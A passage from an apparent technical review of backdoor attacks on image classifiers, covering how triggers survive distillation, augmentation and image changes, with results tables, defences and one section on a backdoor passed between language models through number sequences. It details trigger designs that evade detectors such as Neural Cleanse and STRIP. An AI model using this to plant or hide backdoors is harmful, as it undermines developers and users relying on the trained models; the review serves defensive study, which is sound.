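Several findings suggest that an ordinary backdoor usually shares too little of the network with normal classification to affect every output. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored networks that fired only when a trigger was present. To measure the separation more precisely, Lee and colleagues identified, for each attack, the four channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature across an image) that contributed most to the target class's score on triggered images. They then compared these channels' activity with that of ordinary channels on 20,000 clean ImageNet images.

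WaNet's four channels ranked at the 0.6th percentile, so they were almost inactive on clean images. Refool's ranked at the 9.9th percentile, the patch's at the 19.6th and the blended pattern's at the 21.2nd. Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of their own attack, which uses patterns already common in clean images and does survive distillation. The two versions' channels in the teachers ranked at the 28.3rd and 79.4th percentiles.

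The ranking supports the explanation but does not fully predict what transfers. The version at the 28.3rd percentile still succeeded 96.7% of the time in a ResNet-18 student, while the blended pattern, only seven points lower, succeeded 0.1% of the time. The percentile gap widens to 30 points (51.8 versus 21.8) when the comparison includes the top eight channels. A channel can also be active on clean images without revealing a backdoor, because the student can learn from that activity only if it changes the teacher's outputs.

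There is also evidence of this separation in the network's weights. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) examines backdoored vision foundation models, which are large image models trained for general use. Its method estimates how learning the trigger changes the weights, then subtracts that change from the backdoored model. This removes the backdoor while preserving the model's performance on clean images, so the two behaviours must depend on largely separate changes to the weights.

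Wang and Zhao suspect that the usual way of training causes this separation. A trigger is easy to recognise, and large training steps let the network learn it quickly as a special case, without having to change how it represents ordinary images. If they are right, a backdoor that works perfectly in the teacher may be especially hard to pass on, because high attack success requires only a reliable special case.

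### Stability and transmission

A backdoor can survive image changes but not distillation. On CIFAR-10, LIRA succeeded 98.4% of the time after a median filter and shrinking, but at most 1.4% of the time in a distilled student. Narcissus also survived the image changes, including the noise that defeated LIRA, but it did not survive distillation.

A test-time transformation tests a trigger's stability because it changes the trigger but not the model. The trigger still works if enough of its pattern remains to activate the existing backdoor.

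In distillation, the trigger stays the same and a new model replaces the old one. The experimenter trains a student h on the teacher's outputs for clean images, then measures how often h(x ⊕ t) is the target class. Even an intact trigger can fail, because the student may never have learned to associate it with that class. The measurement tests transmission, meaning whether a signal about the trigger passes from teacher to student during training.

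Making a trigger larger, brighter or more tolerant of cropping therefore does not by itself help the backdoor survive distillation. These changes make triggered images easier to recognise, but the practitioner's images still contain no trigger. To make the backdoor transfer, an attacker has to make it affect the teacher's outputs on the images used to train the student.

### Distillation weight and temperature

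Wang and Zhao built a backdoor to do this. They added it to an already trained clean teacher in very small training steps, so that it also slightly altered the teacher's outputs on clean images. They then varied the settings that a victim would choose. Both tables below show MobileNet-V2 students distilled on CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-34 teacher in which the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. The first table uses a temperature of 5.

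| Distillation weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 18.5% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Clean accuracy | 90.1% | 90.2% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 88.1% |

In the second, the distillation weight is 0.5.

| Temperature | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 21.1% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Clean accuracy | 89.0% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% |

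For an image from any class other than the target, the true label gives the target class a probability of zero, so the label term of the loss always pushes the student's target score down. When the teacher's outputs have a weight of 0.1, the label term counts nine times as much as they do and cancels most of the backdoor's small signal. At a weight of 0.9, the ratio is reversed. Most of the increase in attack success comes between 0.1 and 0.3, so a victim can inherit this backdoor without relying heavily on the teacher.

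Temperature works as in the example with three scores. At temperature 1, the teacher's small preference for the target class almost vanishes beside the probability of the correct class. At temperature 3, the student can learn from it. Attack success then levels off, which Wang and Zhao attribute to the outputs becoming too similar across images. Hinton and colleagues' analysis suggests another reason. When the temperature is high compared with the scores, and both networks' scores average zero on each image, the pull on the student's score for class i is approximately:

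(zᵢ − vᵢ) / N

Here zᵢ is the student's score, vᵢ is the teacher's and N is the number of classes. The temperature no longer appears, so raising it further should make little difference. Consistent with this, attack success changes by less than half a percentage point between temperatures of 5 and 9.

In this experiment, a distillation weight of 0.1 kept clean accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the best result. However, the students had little to gain from imitating the backdoored teacher, because it classified only 87.2% of clean images correctly, fewer than any of them did. With a much better teacher, a low weight would sacrifice more of the benefit of distillation. The low weight also did not remove the backdoor completely. The trigger's success rate was still 18.5%, well above the 3.7% that Wang and Zhao measured when they applied a trigger of the same kind to a student of an untampered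 teacher.

These figures concern one attack designed to transfer, and the same settings do not make an ordinary backdoor transfer. When Wang and Zhao made the training steps 100 times larger, the attack succeeded every time in the teacher but only 3.6% of the time in the student, at a distillation weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 5. Lee and colleagues' patch also failed at a weight of 0.7 and a temperature of 4. A higher weight or temperature strengthens the backdoor signal only if the teacher's outputs already contain one.

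Lee and colleagues found a similar effect of distillation weight with their attack on ImageNet. With a pattern in a fixed corner of the image, the attack's success rate in the student rose from 52.5% at a weight of 0.5 to 94.8% at 0.7. With broad patterns across the whole image, it was already 94.8% at 0.5. The weight at which a student becomes vulnerable therefore depends on the attack, and Wang and Zhao's results do not establish a safe weight for other backdoors.

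### Transfer without a visible trigger

Distilling on clean images blocks a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves the teacher's outputs on those images unchanged. Hong and colleagues replaced the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images with small patches taken from a single large photograph. The patches had no added trigger, but at least three of the ten backdoors still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the students. Unfamiliar images can apparently cause a backdoor to affect the teacher's outputs even when ordinary photographs do not.

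A more surprising exception comes from language models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then distilled it into a student using 90,000 number sequences that contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training set, and for none of those with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teacher had not been trained on. The student had therefore learned part of the condition as well as the response.

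Teacher and student in that experiment came from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an earlier theoretical account of why this could matter. In simplified form, let the student have weights θ and the teacher weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the backdoor. Let J describe how the outputs on some unrelated input change with the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. If training reduces half the square of this difference with step size η, the student's weights change by:

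ηJᵀJΔ

The product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, the step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, even on inputs unrelated to the backdoor. This argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, so it does not apply when their architectures differ, as when a MobileNet learns from a ResNet. Two networks with the same architecture may also start from different weights.

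Transfer may not require shared starting weights, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that traits passed between language models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. But those traits were preferences, which may be easier to pass on than a backdoor's condition and response.

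## Triggers designed to withstand changes to the image

An attacker can make a trigger withstand crops, flips and resizing by putting several copies of it in the image, training the network on altered copies of the image, using a property of the whole image as the trigger, or optimising the trigger against simulated augmentation. In published tests, these designs mostly withstand the changes their makers planned for, but most are vulnerable to some other change.

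### A patch in every corner

Turner and colleagues put the same small pattern in all four corners of each poisoned image, mirrored so that a left-right flip doesn't change the overall trigger. Using four copies also protects the trigger against cropping.

A common way to augment CIFAR-10, which Li and colleagues use, is to add a 4-pixel border to the 32 × 32 image and cut a random 32 × 32 window from the resulting 40 × 40 square. The window can start at nine positions in each direction, numbered here from 0 to 8, so there are 81 possible crops. A 3 × 3 patch in the bottom right corner stays whole only if the window reaches the image's right and bottom edges, which requires a position of 4 or more in both directions. Five of the nine positions qualify, so the share of crops with a whole patch is:

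(5 × 5) / 81 = 25 / 81 ≈ 31%

A patch in the top left corner stays whole only when the crop's position is 4 or less in both directions. In each direction, the position is always either at most 4 or at least 4, so with a patch in each corner, all 81 crops contain at least one whole patch.

Turner and colleagues trained with left-right flips and two-pixel crops, using "frog" as the target class. One patch worked about as well as four without augmentation, but with augmentation the single patch became essentially ineffective and the four patches worked better than before. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to classify, which encourages the network to rely on the trigger.

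Pal and colleagues' single corner patches, by contrast, still succeeded every time after training with crops and flips. Patch size may partly explain this. With a 4-pixel border, a 3 × 3 corner patch is completely missing from 32 of the 81 possible crops, but at least one pixel of a 5 × 5 patch always remains. Turner and colleagues' attack also keeps the correct labels, so when a crop removes the patch, the network can still learn the label from the object.

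Four patches are easier to notice than one, so Turner and colleagues also tested a faint version of the pattern. This version worked when they poisoned at least 300 of the 50,000 training images. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern at test time, and it succeeded almost every time wherever the faint one succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Shrinking the test image defeats the design because it moves and blurs all four patches at once. In Li and colleagues' tests, shrinking by two pixels reduced attack success to 67.1% on VGG-19 and 24.2% on ResNet-34, and shrinking by four reduced it to below 5% on both. These figures may overstate the weakness, because Li and colleagues kept the patches in fixed positions during training. Cutting three pixels from every edge and enlarging the rest should be a simpler countermeasure, since it removes all four patches and keeps 66% of the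 image's area.

### Training on altered copies

Li and colleagues' training on randomly flipped and shrunken triggers, which let the patch succeed every time under the same changes, teaches the network to associate a whole family of patterns with the target class. If w stands for the network's weights and T_θ for a random change with settings θ, training looks for:

min over w of E_θ [ loss on clean images + loss on T_θ(x ⊕ t) with label c ]

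Training on every possible change would take too long, so the attacker applies a randomly chosen change to each poisoned image each time it is used in training. The attacker also changes the clean images, because the black border left by shrinking could otherwise become a trigger.

After this training, a faint blended square succeeded at least 98.7% of the time under flipping and four-pixel shrinking, and the four-corner attack succeeded at least 86.3% of the time. When there are few poisoned images, training the model on more patterns makes the attack less successful. On VGG-19, the four-corner attack's success on unaltered images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%.

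Saliency maps help explain the improvement. After training on altered copies, the most influential pixels stay on the trigger when the image is shrunk, instead of moving to the object. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) also tested the method on photographs of printed CIFAR-10 images with the patch, taken from near and far. The network trained on altered copies assigned all the photographs to the target class, while the ordinary backdoored network assigned none. The paper shows only a few pictures, so the experiment doesn't establish a success rate.

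Other triggers benefit less from training on altered copies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Ink*, trained several attacks this way and tested them against four changes. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19. It omits flipping, which had almost no effect on these triggers. FTrojan hides a faint pattern in the image's middle and high spatial frequencies, and Poison Ink is Zhang and colleagues' own trigger.

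| Trigger | No change | Shrinking with padding | 15° rotation | Cropping and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 22.0% | 77.3% | 39.8% |
| Faint checkerboard | 99.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% | 9.0% |
| Wave-like stripes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| FTrojan | 97.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Poison Ink | 99.9% | 83.1% | 96.9% | 87.5% |

Zhang and colleagues think the checkerboard network overfitted, learning to tolerate rotation but not the other changes. FTrojan shows how much training on altered copies can help. Without them, its success rate was 10.0% after shrinking and 9.6% after cropping, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

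The patch's 22.0% under shrinking is far below the 100% that Li and colleagues report. They poisoned a quarter of the training set, compared with a tenth in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which may account for part of the gap. *Color Backdoor*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, criticises the method for needing so many poisoned images and for failing against changes left out of training. An attacker who only supplies a dataset can include altered copies, but cannot generate new ones for each pass through the data. Varied triggers can also help a backdoor transfer to a distilled student.

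### Colour hidden in the edges

Poison Ink hides its trigger in the outlines of objects. When someone rotates or shrinks a picture of a dog, the dog's outline changes with it but is still an outline. Zhang and colleagues give the outlines a chosen colour and use a neural network to blend that colour faintly into the image. Because every image has different outlines, the trigger is different for each one.

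The blending network is trained together with a second network that has to recover the coloured outlines after random crops, flips and rotations. When these random changes were left out of training, attack success under resizing fell from 99.95% to 43.7%. Hiding one fixed picture in every image instead of the outlines succeeded only 13.4% of the time, even when the images were not changed.

On 100 classes of ImageNet, Poison Ink succeeded at least 96.1% of the time under all four changes. Its lowest rate on CIFAR-10 was 83.1%, after shrinking the images. However, these results also depend on training the classifier on altered copies. Without that training, shrinking reduced success on CIFAR-10 to 39.8%, so outlines alone do not make the trigger stable.

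Wave-like stripes were more stable than Poison Ink on CIFAR-10, but they are easy to see. Zhang and colleagues showed 30 volunteers pairs of clean and triggered images and asked which was clean. The volunteers always recognised the striped images. With Poison Ink, they chose wrongly 53.3% of the time on ImageNet and 46.7% on CIFAR-10, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Blurring weakens Poison Ink's trigger on small images. A 3 × 3 blur reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 40.6%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 92.9% to 52.5%. On ImageNet the same blur left attack success at 90.4%, probably because three pixels are a much smaller part of an image 224 pixels wide. Poison Ink also needs a fair number of poisoned images. It succeeded 10.5% of the time when Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 94.2% when they poisoned 3%.

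### A colour shift across the whole image

*Color Backdoor* uses a trigger that has no position or shape. Jiang and colleagues add the same small colour shift t to every pixel pᵢ:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + t

When a trigger shifts the colour of the whole image, cropping, flipping or shrinking the image leaves the shift in every remaining pixel. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so a slightly tinted photograph still looks natural. Jiang and colleagues search for a colour shift that a network learns easily, within limits on how much the image may change. Image variance, a statistic of the pixel values, is another whole-image trigger.

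Jiang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and compared their trigger with earlier ones. The table shows attack success rates. DeepSweep is a defence by Qiu and colleagues.

| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | Shrinking by 2 pixels | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Photo filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Reflection | 92.5% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
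| Patch | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |

The photo filter and the reflection also cover the whole image, and they withstand shrinking about as well as the colour shift. The three triggers differ clearly only under JPEG compression. Covering the whole image therefore protects a trigger against changes in position, but not necessarily against loss of fine detail.

An opposite colour shift cancels the trigger, but the defender does not know which shift the attacker chose. Jiang and colleagues applied random colour shifts to the test images 50 times. The attack's success rate dropped sharply when the random shift was opposite to the trigger's, and otherwise changed little or rose. Randomly varying hue and saturation during training did not stop the attack either. On CIFAR-10, it still succeeded between 81.6% and 96.8% of the time across triggers built in six colour spaces.

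A defender may not need to know the shift, though. Let m be the average colour of the clean image. Adding t to every pixel also adds t to the average, so subtracting the average removes the trigger:

(pᵢ + t) − (m + t) = pᵢ − m

The cancellation is exact only if the defender works in the attacker's colour space and no pixel value has reached the limit of its range. It also removes information that belongs to the image, such as the overall blue of a sky, so clean accuracy would probably fall unless the classifier was trained on images corrected in the same way.

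### Transformations as triggers and malicious augmentation

A transformation can itself be the trigger. *BATT* (2022) uses rotation, and a tilted photograph does not look suspicious. The obvious countermeasure is to straighten the image before classifying it, but this requires a reliable way to determine its correct orientation.

Augmentation software also produces transformations of this kind, so it can introduce a backdoor. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) consider a victim who has a clean dataset but uses an augmentation routine written by someone else. The routine applies a chosen transformation to some images during training and changes their labels to the target class. The stored dataset is unchanged, so inspecting it will not reveal the attack.

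Rance and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks this way. The trigger rates below include images already in the target class, which is why the rate is 10.1% without an attack.

| Trigger applied by the routine | Clean accuracy | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10.1% |
| 45° rotation | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| Blur | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Inverted colours | 94.1% | 99.0% |
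| Upside-down flip | 92.5% | 98.7% |

Training the networks with ordinary flips and small shifts as well did not prevent the attack. Rance and colleagues argue that the stronger augmentation that Borgnia and colleagues proposed as a defence would also be less effective here, because later changes to an image do not reverse the malicious one. They did not test CutMix as a defence, but they used it as a trigger, with a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10.

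Checking the labels after augmentation would expose this version of the attack, but two other versions don't change the labels. In one, a generative network that is supposed to produce extra training images sometimes adds a trigger to them. In the other, the augmentation routine chooses the settings of legitimate transformations so that clean images change the network's weights roughly as poisoned images would.

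### Triggers trained through augmentation

Contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels, depends on augmentation. The network receives two randomly altered versions of each image and learns to give them similar internal features, and to give different images dissimilar ones. Developers then use labelled images to train a small classifier on those features.

An attacker can exploit this by adding a trigger to images of the target class. If one altered version shows the trigger and the other shows the object, training pulls their features together. But the augmentation may damage the trigger, and the training also pushes different triggered images apart, which weakens the association. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, address both problems by simulating the victim's training while they design the trigger. If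 g is the network that adds the trigger, they look for:

max over g of E [ similarity( φ(a₁(g(x))), φ(a₂(r)) ) ]

Here a₁ and a₂ are random augmentations, r is an image of the target class, and φ gives the features of a simulated victim network trained on the poisoned data. The optimisation alternates between training the simulated victim and improving the trigger. The resulting trigger is a faint pattern that depends on the image and spreads across it, so cropping rarely removes it.

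Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of a 100-class ImageNet subset and tested three contrastive methods. CTRL and SSL backdoor are earlier attacks that did not optimise their triggers in this way.

| Contrastive method | Optimised trigger | CTRL | SSL backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 96.5% | 46.6% | 6.2% |
| BYOL | 99.8% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| SimSiam | 98.6% | 35.6% | 13.1% |

The simulated victim used SimSiam, so the trigger also works when the attacker guesses the victim's training method wrong. When Sun and colleagues optimised a CIFAR-10 trigger without training the simulated victim on poisoned data, attack success against SimSiam fell from 84.6% to 17.4%.

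When the victim added blur to the augmentations, the optimised trigger still succeeded 99.1% of the time, while CTRL fell to 1.0%. But Sun and colleagues had included blur when optimising their trigger, so this result does not show that it withstands unexpected changes. Noise might defeat it, since noise defeated LIRA, another faint optimised pattern, on CIFAR-10.

The trigger also largely survived distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images, with attack success falling from 90.3% to 81.1%. This may be because the optimisation makes triggered images resemble the target class in the network's features, so a student that learns to recognise the class may also respond to the trigger.

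Some of Sun and colleagues' supplementary results conflict with their main results. One table reports a success rate of only 12.2% against SimCLR at a setting they also use in an experiment where the attack works well. Another reports a 90.9% attack success rate for a network with no backdoor. Some entries are probably in the wrong place, but the conflict makes independent replication more important.

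### Why a tolerant trigger is easier to find

Defenders can look for a backdoor by searching for a pattern that makes the network assign many different images to the same class. The search starts with an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that most increases the class's score. If only one exact pattern activates the backdoor, the score barely changes until the search is very close to that pattern, and a single adjustment can overshoot it. If many similar patterns work, the score rises more gradually and over a wider range of patterns, so the search is more likely to find one that works.

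Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping*, measure this tolerance with what they call the trigger effective radius. For a triggered image x′, it is the size of the smallest change ε to the trigger's pixels that alters the network's answer:

r(x′) = min ‖ε‖ such that f(x′ + ε) ≠ f(x′)

They averaged this radius over many images. For ten attacks on CIFAR-10, they compared the average with how well Neural Cleanse, a widely used search method, distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection scores (r² = 0.60).

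Ten attacks are a small sample, and the radius measures tolerance to changes in pixel values, not to cropping or rotation, so a patch that works in many positions may still have a small radius. Detection also depends on which kind of trigger the search is designed to find. Neural Cleanse searches for one small fixed pattern, and it detected neither Poison Ink, whose trigger changes with every image, nor the colour shift, which covers every pixel. The trade-off is therefore best supported for fixed patterns.

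A trigger that tolerates changes to the image can also make individual triggered images easier to detect. A detector called STRIP blends an image with several clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since blending would change the prediction for an ordinary image. The colour shift escapes STRIP because blending destroys it, according to Jiang and colleagues, so even this trigger fails under some changes.

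A pattern that activates a backdoor may not be the attacker's trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that if a trigger tolerates most small changes, other patterns must activate the same backdoor. They tested four attacks, including a patch and WaNet, on three image datasets. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, alternative patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

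Abad and colleagues found these patterns by optimising changes to individual images, a method that can also fool networks without a backdoor. A high success rate therefore does not prove that a pattern uses the backdoor, so they also measured whether the pattern shifts the network's features in the same direction as the original trigger. If it does, a defender who finds and removes only one pattern may still have a backdoored network.

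## Image variance as a trigger: a design meant to survive both

Most triggers are patterns an attacker adds to an image, so clean distillation data do not contain them. *RSBA* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses pixel variance, which every photograph already has and which measures how much its pixels differ in brightness. Variance is high in a photograph of a zebra in bright sun and low in one of a ship in fog. The classifier learns to assign high-variance images to the target class, and the attacker activates the backdoor by raising an image's variance.

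Liu and colleagues expected a trigger based on image variance to survive both augmentation and distillation. Flipping or slightly cropping an image hardly changes its variance. Almost any dataset used for distillation will also include some high-variance images, which the backdoored teacher will mislabel.

Liu and colleagues first posted this work as *Launching a Robust Backdoor Attack under Capability Constrained Scenarios*, then renamed it *RSBA*, and now call it *INK*. The tables in *INK* still use the name RSBA. RSBA-CI ("clean image") changes labels but leaves every image unchanged. RSBA-CL ("clean label") alters images but keeps their correct labels.

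### Measuring variance

Take an image that is h pixels high and w pixels wide, and average the colour channels at each position to get a grey value Gⱼₖ. If m is the mean of these grey values, the variance is:

S(x) = Σⱼₖ (Gⱼₖ − m)² / (hw − 1)

A uniformly grey picture has a variance of zero. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the variance is highest, at about 16,300, when half the pixels are black and half are white.

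In the label-only attack, the attacker relabels the highest-variance training images with the target label. The first version of the paper shows how success depends on the share of images relabelled.

| Share relabelled | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | Not reported | 96.2% | Not reported |
| 0.5% | 85.7% | 99.8% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
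| 1% | 84.7% | 99.7% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| 2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 93.9% | 99.0% |

The clean-label attack must create the same association without changing any labels. The attacker makes some target-class images harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues did, and raises their variance. The attacker also lowers the variance of images from other classes where it is naturally high, so that high variance occurs only with the target label. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues altered 245 airplanes (the target class) and 1,745 other images, and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time. They prepared the images using one network, but the attack also succeeded at least 96.9% of the time on four other architectures trained on them.

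### Natural features as triggers

A network can learn to rely on a natural property of images in the same way as on a planted pattern. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define a feature as a function φ that equals 1 when an image has some property and 0 when it does not. For a patch attack, the property is the presence of the patch. For the variance attack, with s as the threshold above which the attacker changes labels, it is:

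φ(x) = 1 if S(x) ≥ s, otherwise 0

Before the attack, images with φ(x) = 1 can belong to any class, so the feature predicts the label poorly. The attacker relabels these images as the target class without adding anything to them, and the feature then predicts that class perfectly.

Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated a natural-looking trigger by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. Some triggers require no tampering with the data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier return "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to return "deer".

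They conclude that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on the trigger being small, and it gave Liu and colleagues' backdoored networks scores close to those of a clean network.

Label-only attacks can use other natural features. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a developer who pays outsiders to label images. The attacker needs a feature that some training images already have and that is easy to add to others. The study measures the attack's success rate separately on images that already have the feature (the natural rate) and on images to which the attacker adds it (the manual rate). The success rates that Liu and colleagues report are manual. The natural rate would better indicate whether the backdoor can pass through distillation, because clean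 distillation data contain only natural examples.

### Crops, rotations and noise

The definition of variance helps predict which image changes should weaken the trigger. The predictions below are calculations, not measurements.

A flip moves the pixels without changing their values, so it leaves the variance exactly the same. Rotating or shrinking an image can replace some of its pixels with a black border. Suppose a share r of the pixels becomes zero, and the remaining pixels have the same mean m and variance S as the whole image. The new variance is approximately:

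(1 − r) · S + r(1 − r) · m²

The second term cannot be negative, so at least 1 − r of the original variance remains. A 45-degree rotation leaves about 17% of the frame empty and preserves at least 83% of the variance. Shrinking the image to 80% of its width and height leaves 36% of the frame empty and preserves at least 64%. If the attacker raises the variance to 1.6 times the threshold, the image stays above the threshold after either change.

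Because of the second term, a border can also increase the variance. If an image with a mean of 120 and a variance of 3,600 is rotated 45 degrees and the corners are filled with black, its variance rises to about 5,000, which might be enough to activate the backdoor in a clean image. The effect is much smaller when the border is close to the image's average brightness.

Random noise also raises the variance, while smoothing lowers it. Smoothing should therefore weaken the trigger more than noise does, and the measured attack success rates mostly agree:

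| Change to the image | CIFAR-10, label-only | CIFAR-10, clean-label | GTSRB, label-only | GTSRB, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 89.8% |
| Optical distortion | 97.7% | 95.4% | 86.9% | 75.8% |
| Affine change | 98.8% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 86.8% |
| Shrinking with padding | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| Median filter and shrinking | 96.8% | 93.8% | 87.6% | 78.3% |

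On CIFAR-10, both attacks did worst under the median filter, which smooths the image. On GTSRB, optical distortion did slightly more damage than the median filter, perhaps because it changes how much of the picture the high-contrast sign occupies. Even at the lowest result, 75.8%, the attack is a serious threat. These results support the claim that a variance trigger withstands changes in position and moderate smoothing.

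The affine test may have been mild, though. Liu and colleagues took all the changes except noise from Qiu and colleagues' DeepSweep defence. DeepSweep's affine change rotates the image by at most four degrees, which leaves only about 3% of the frame empty. But it also shifts the image by up to 16% of its width and height, which can remove much more of the picture.

Qiu and colleagues selected these changes because they did most to weaken three existing attacks while keeping clean accuracy above 70%. Their triggers were a watermark, a small corner pattern and a faint perturbation. None of these triggers depended on the image's overall contrast, so the researchers had no reason to favour functions that change it.

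The first version of the variance paper included two more changes from DeepSweep, both combining a median filter with a brightness adjustment called gamma correction. The label-only attack succeeded 100% of the time under both, but so did WaNet, which is vulnerable to smoothing and had succeeded only 39.9% of the time under the other median filter. Most likely, the two filters themselves made the networks assign almost every image to the target class. A clean accuracy figure would show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues do not report one, and *RSBA* omits both filters from its results.

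### Changing the contrast

The results for *RSBA* and *INK* do not include an ordinary change of contrast, the change most likely to affect variance. Multiplying every pixel's distance from the mean by k multiplies the variance by k²:

S(m + k(x − m)) = k² · S(x)

If an attacker doubles an image's contrast, its variance quadruples. A user who then halves the contrast restores the original image, except for pixels that the attacker pushed past black or white.

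The user does not need to know how much the attacker changed the contrast. Subtracting the mean from each pixel and dividing by the standard deviation gives every image a variance of 1:

x′ = (x − m) / √S(x)

An image and a copy with stretched contrast then become identical, so the classifier must give them the same label. Subtracting only the mean removes Jiang and colleagues' colour shift but leaves the variance unchanged.

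Normalising each image this way should largely prevent the attack if the victim does it before training. The relabelled images would no longer stand out by their variance and would mostly act as ordinary labelling errors. The network might still learn some of the association, because high-variance photographs tend to have large areas close to black and white, and normalisation preserves that arrangement. If the victim normalises images only at test time, clean accuracy may also fall, since the network learned from images with different contrasts.

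Liu and colleagues assume that the victim standardises images using one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, rather than normalising each image separately. This divides every image's variance by about the same number, so images with high variance still stand out.

Random contrast changes during training might weaken the backdoor too. If each pass multiplies contrast by a random factor of 0.6 to 1.4, the variance changes by a factor of 0.36 to 1.96. A relabelled image would then often have less variance than a correctly labelled one. Qiu and colleagues' library already included random contrast changes and histogram equalisation, which spreads grey values evenly across the available range. Equalisation would give nearly all images a variance of about 5,400, whether or not they carried the trigger.

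Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on networks trained without standardisation. They used the image's variance divided by its mean as the feature and activated the backdoor by standardising the image, which brings the mean close to zero and makes the ratio large. On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack succeeded 98.7% of the time and the clean-label attack 89.5%, and clean accuracy was within about 0.3 percentage points of an untampered network's.

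This trigger is less practical than those results suggest. Standardisation makes every pixel darker than the dataset average negative, and an ordinary image file cannot store negative brightness. A dark image can even have a negative mean, which makes the ratio negative instead of large. The network may therefore have responded to pixel values outside its training range. Applying the same trigger to an untampered network would show how often that happens.

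### Passing the rule to a student

The label-only attack trains the teacher to mislabel natural photographs with high variance, so it changes the teacher's outputs on clean distillation images. When the attacker relabels 1% of CIFAR-10, about 500 of the 50,000 clean training images lie above the variance threshold. If the teacher labels them all as airplanes, the student receives hundreds of mislabeled images, several times the 75 altered images that Turner and colleagues needed for a patch.

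The distillation weight affects how strongly the student learns from these mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the loss on a single image is smallest when the student's probabilities are:

q = (1 − α) · true label + α · teacher's probabilities

Here the true label counts as a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the teacher is certain that a high-variance picture of a dog shows an airplane. The ideal student would give "airplane" a probability of α and "dog" a probability of 1 − α, so it would choose the teacher's answer only if α is above one half. A lower α might still be enough for a triggered image, whose variance can be higher than that of any clean image in the training data. Without knowing the α that Liu and colleagues used, we can't tell how widely their success rates apply.

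### The problem with the proof

Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the backdoor survives distillation. It assumes that pixel values are independent draws from a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the relative spread of the variance, meaning its standard deviation divided by its average, is:

√( 2 / (n − 1) )

Here n is the number of pixels. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the spread is only 4.4%. Nearly all images would have about the same variance, and the top 1% would start only about 10% above the average. This contradicts the attack's premise that variance naturally separates images into groups.

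In such a dataset, the trigger would also be as rare in clean images as a patch is. Doubling an average image's variance would put that variance more than 22 standard deviations above the average, so the student would almost never see a clean image like that.

In real photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If a photograph behaved like 20 independent patches instead of 1,024 independent pixels, the spread would be about 32%. Variance could then separate images well enough for the attack to work, but a proof would need a more realistic model of photographs. The evidence that the backdoor survives distillation therefore comes from the experiments.

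### Success after distillation

Liu and colleagues tested both attacks in the settings where WaNet and LIRA had almost no effect in the students. The CIFAR-9 setting uses CIFAR-10 without airplanes, so the student's training data contains no real examples of the target class. The GTSRB figures in that column come from the corresponding setting for road signs.

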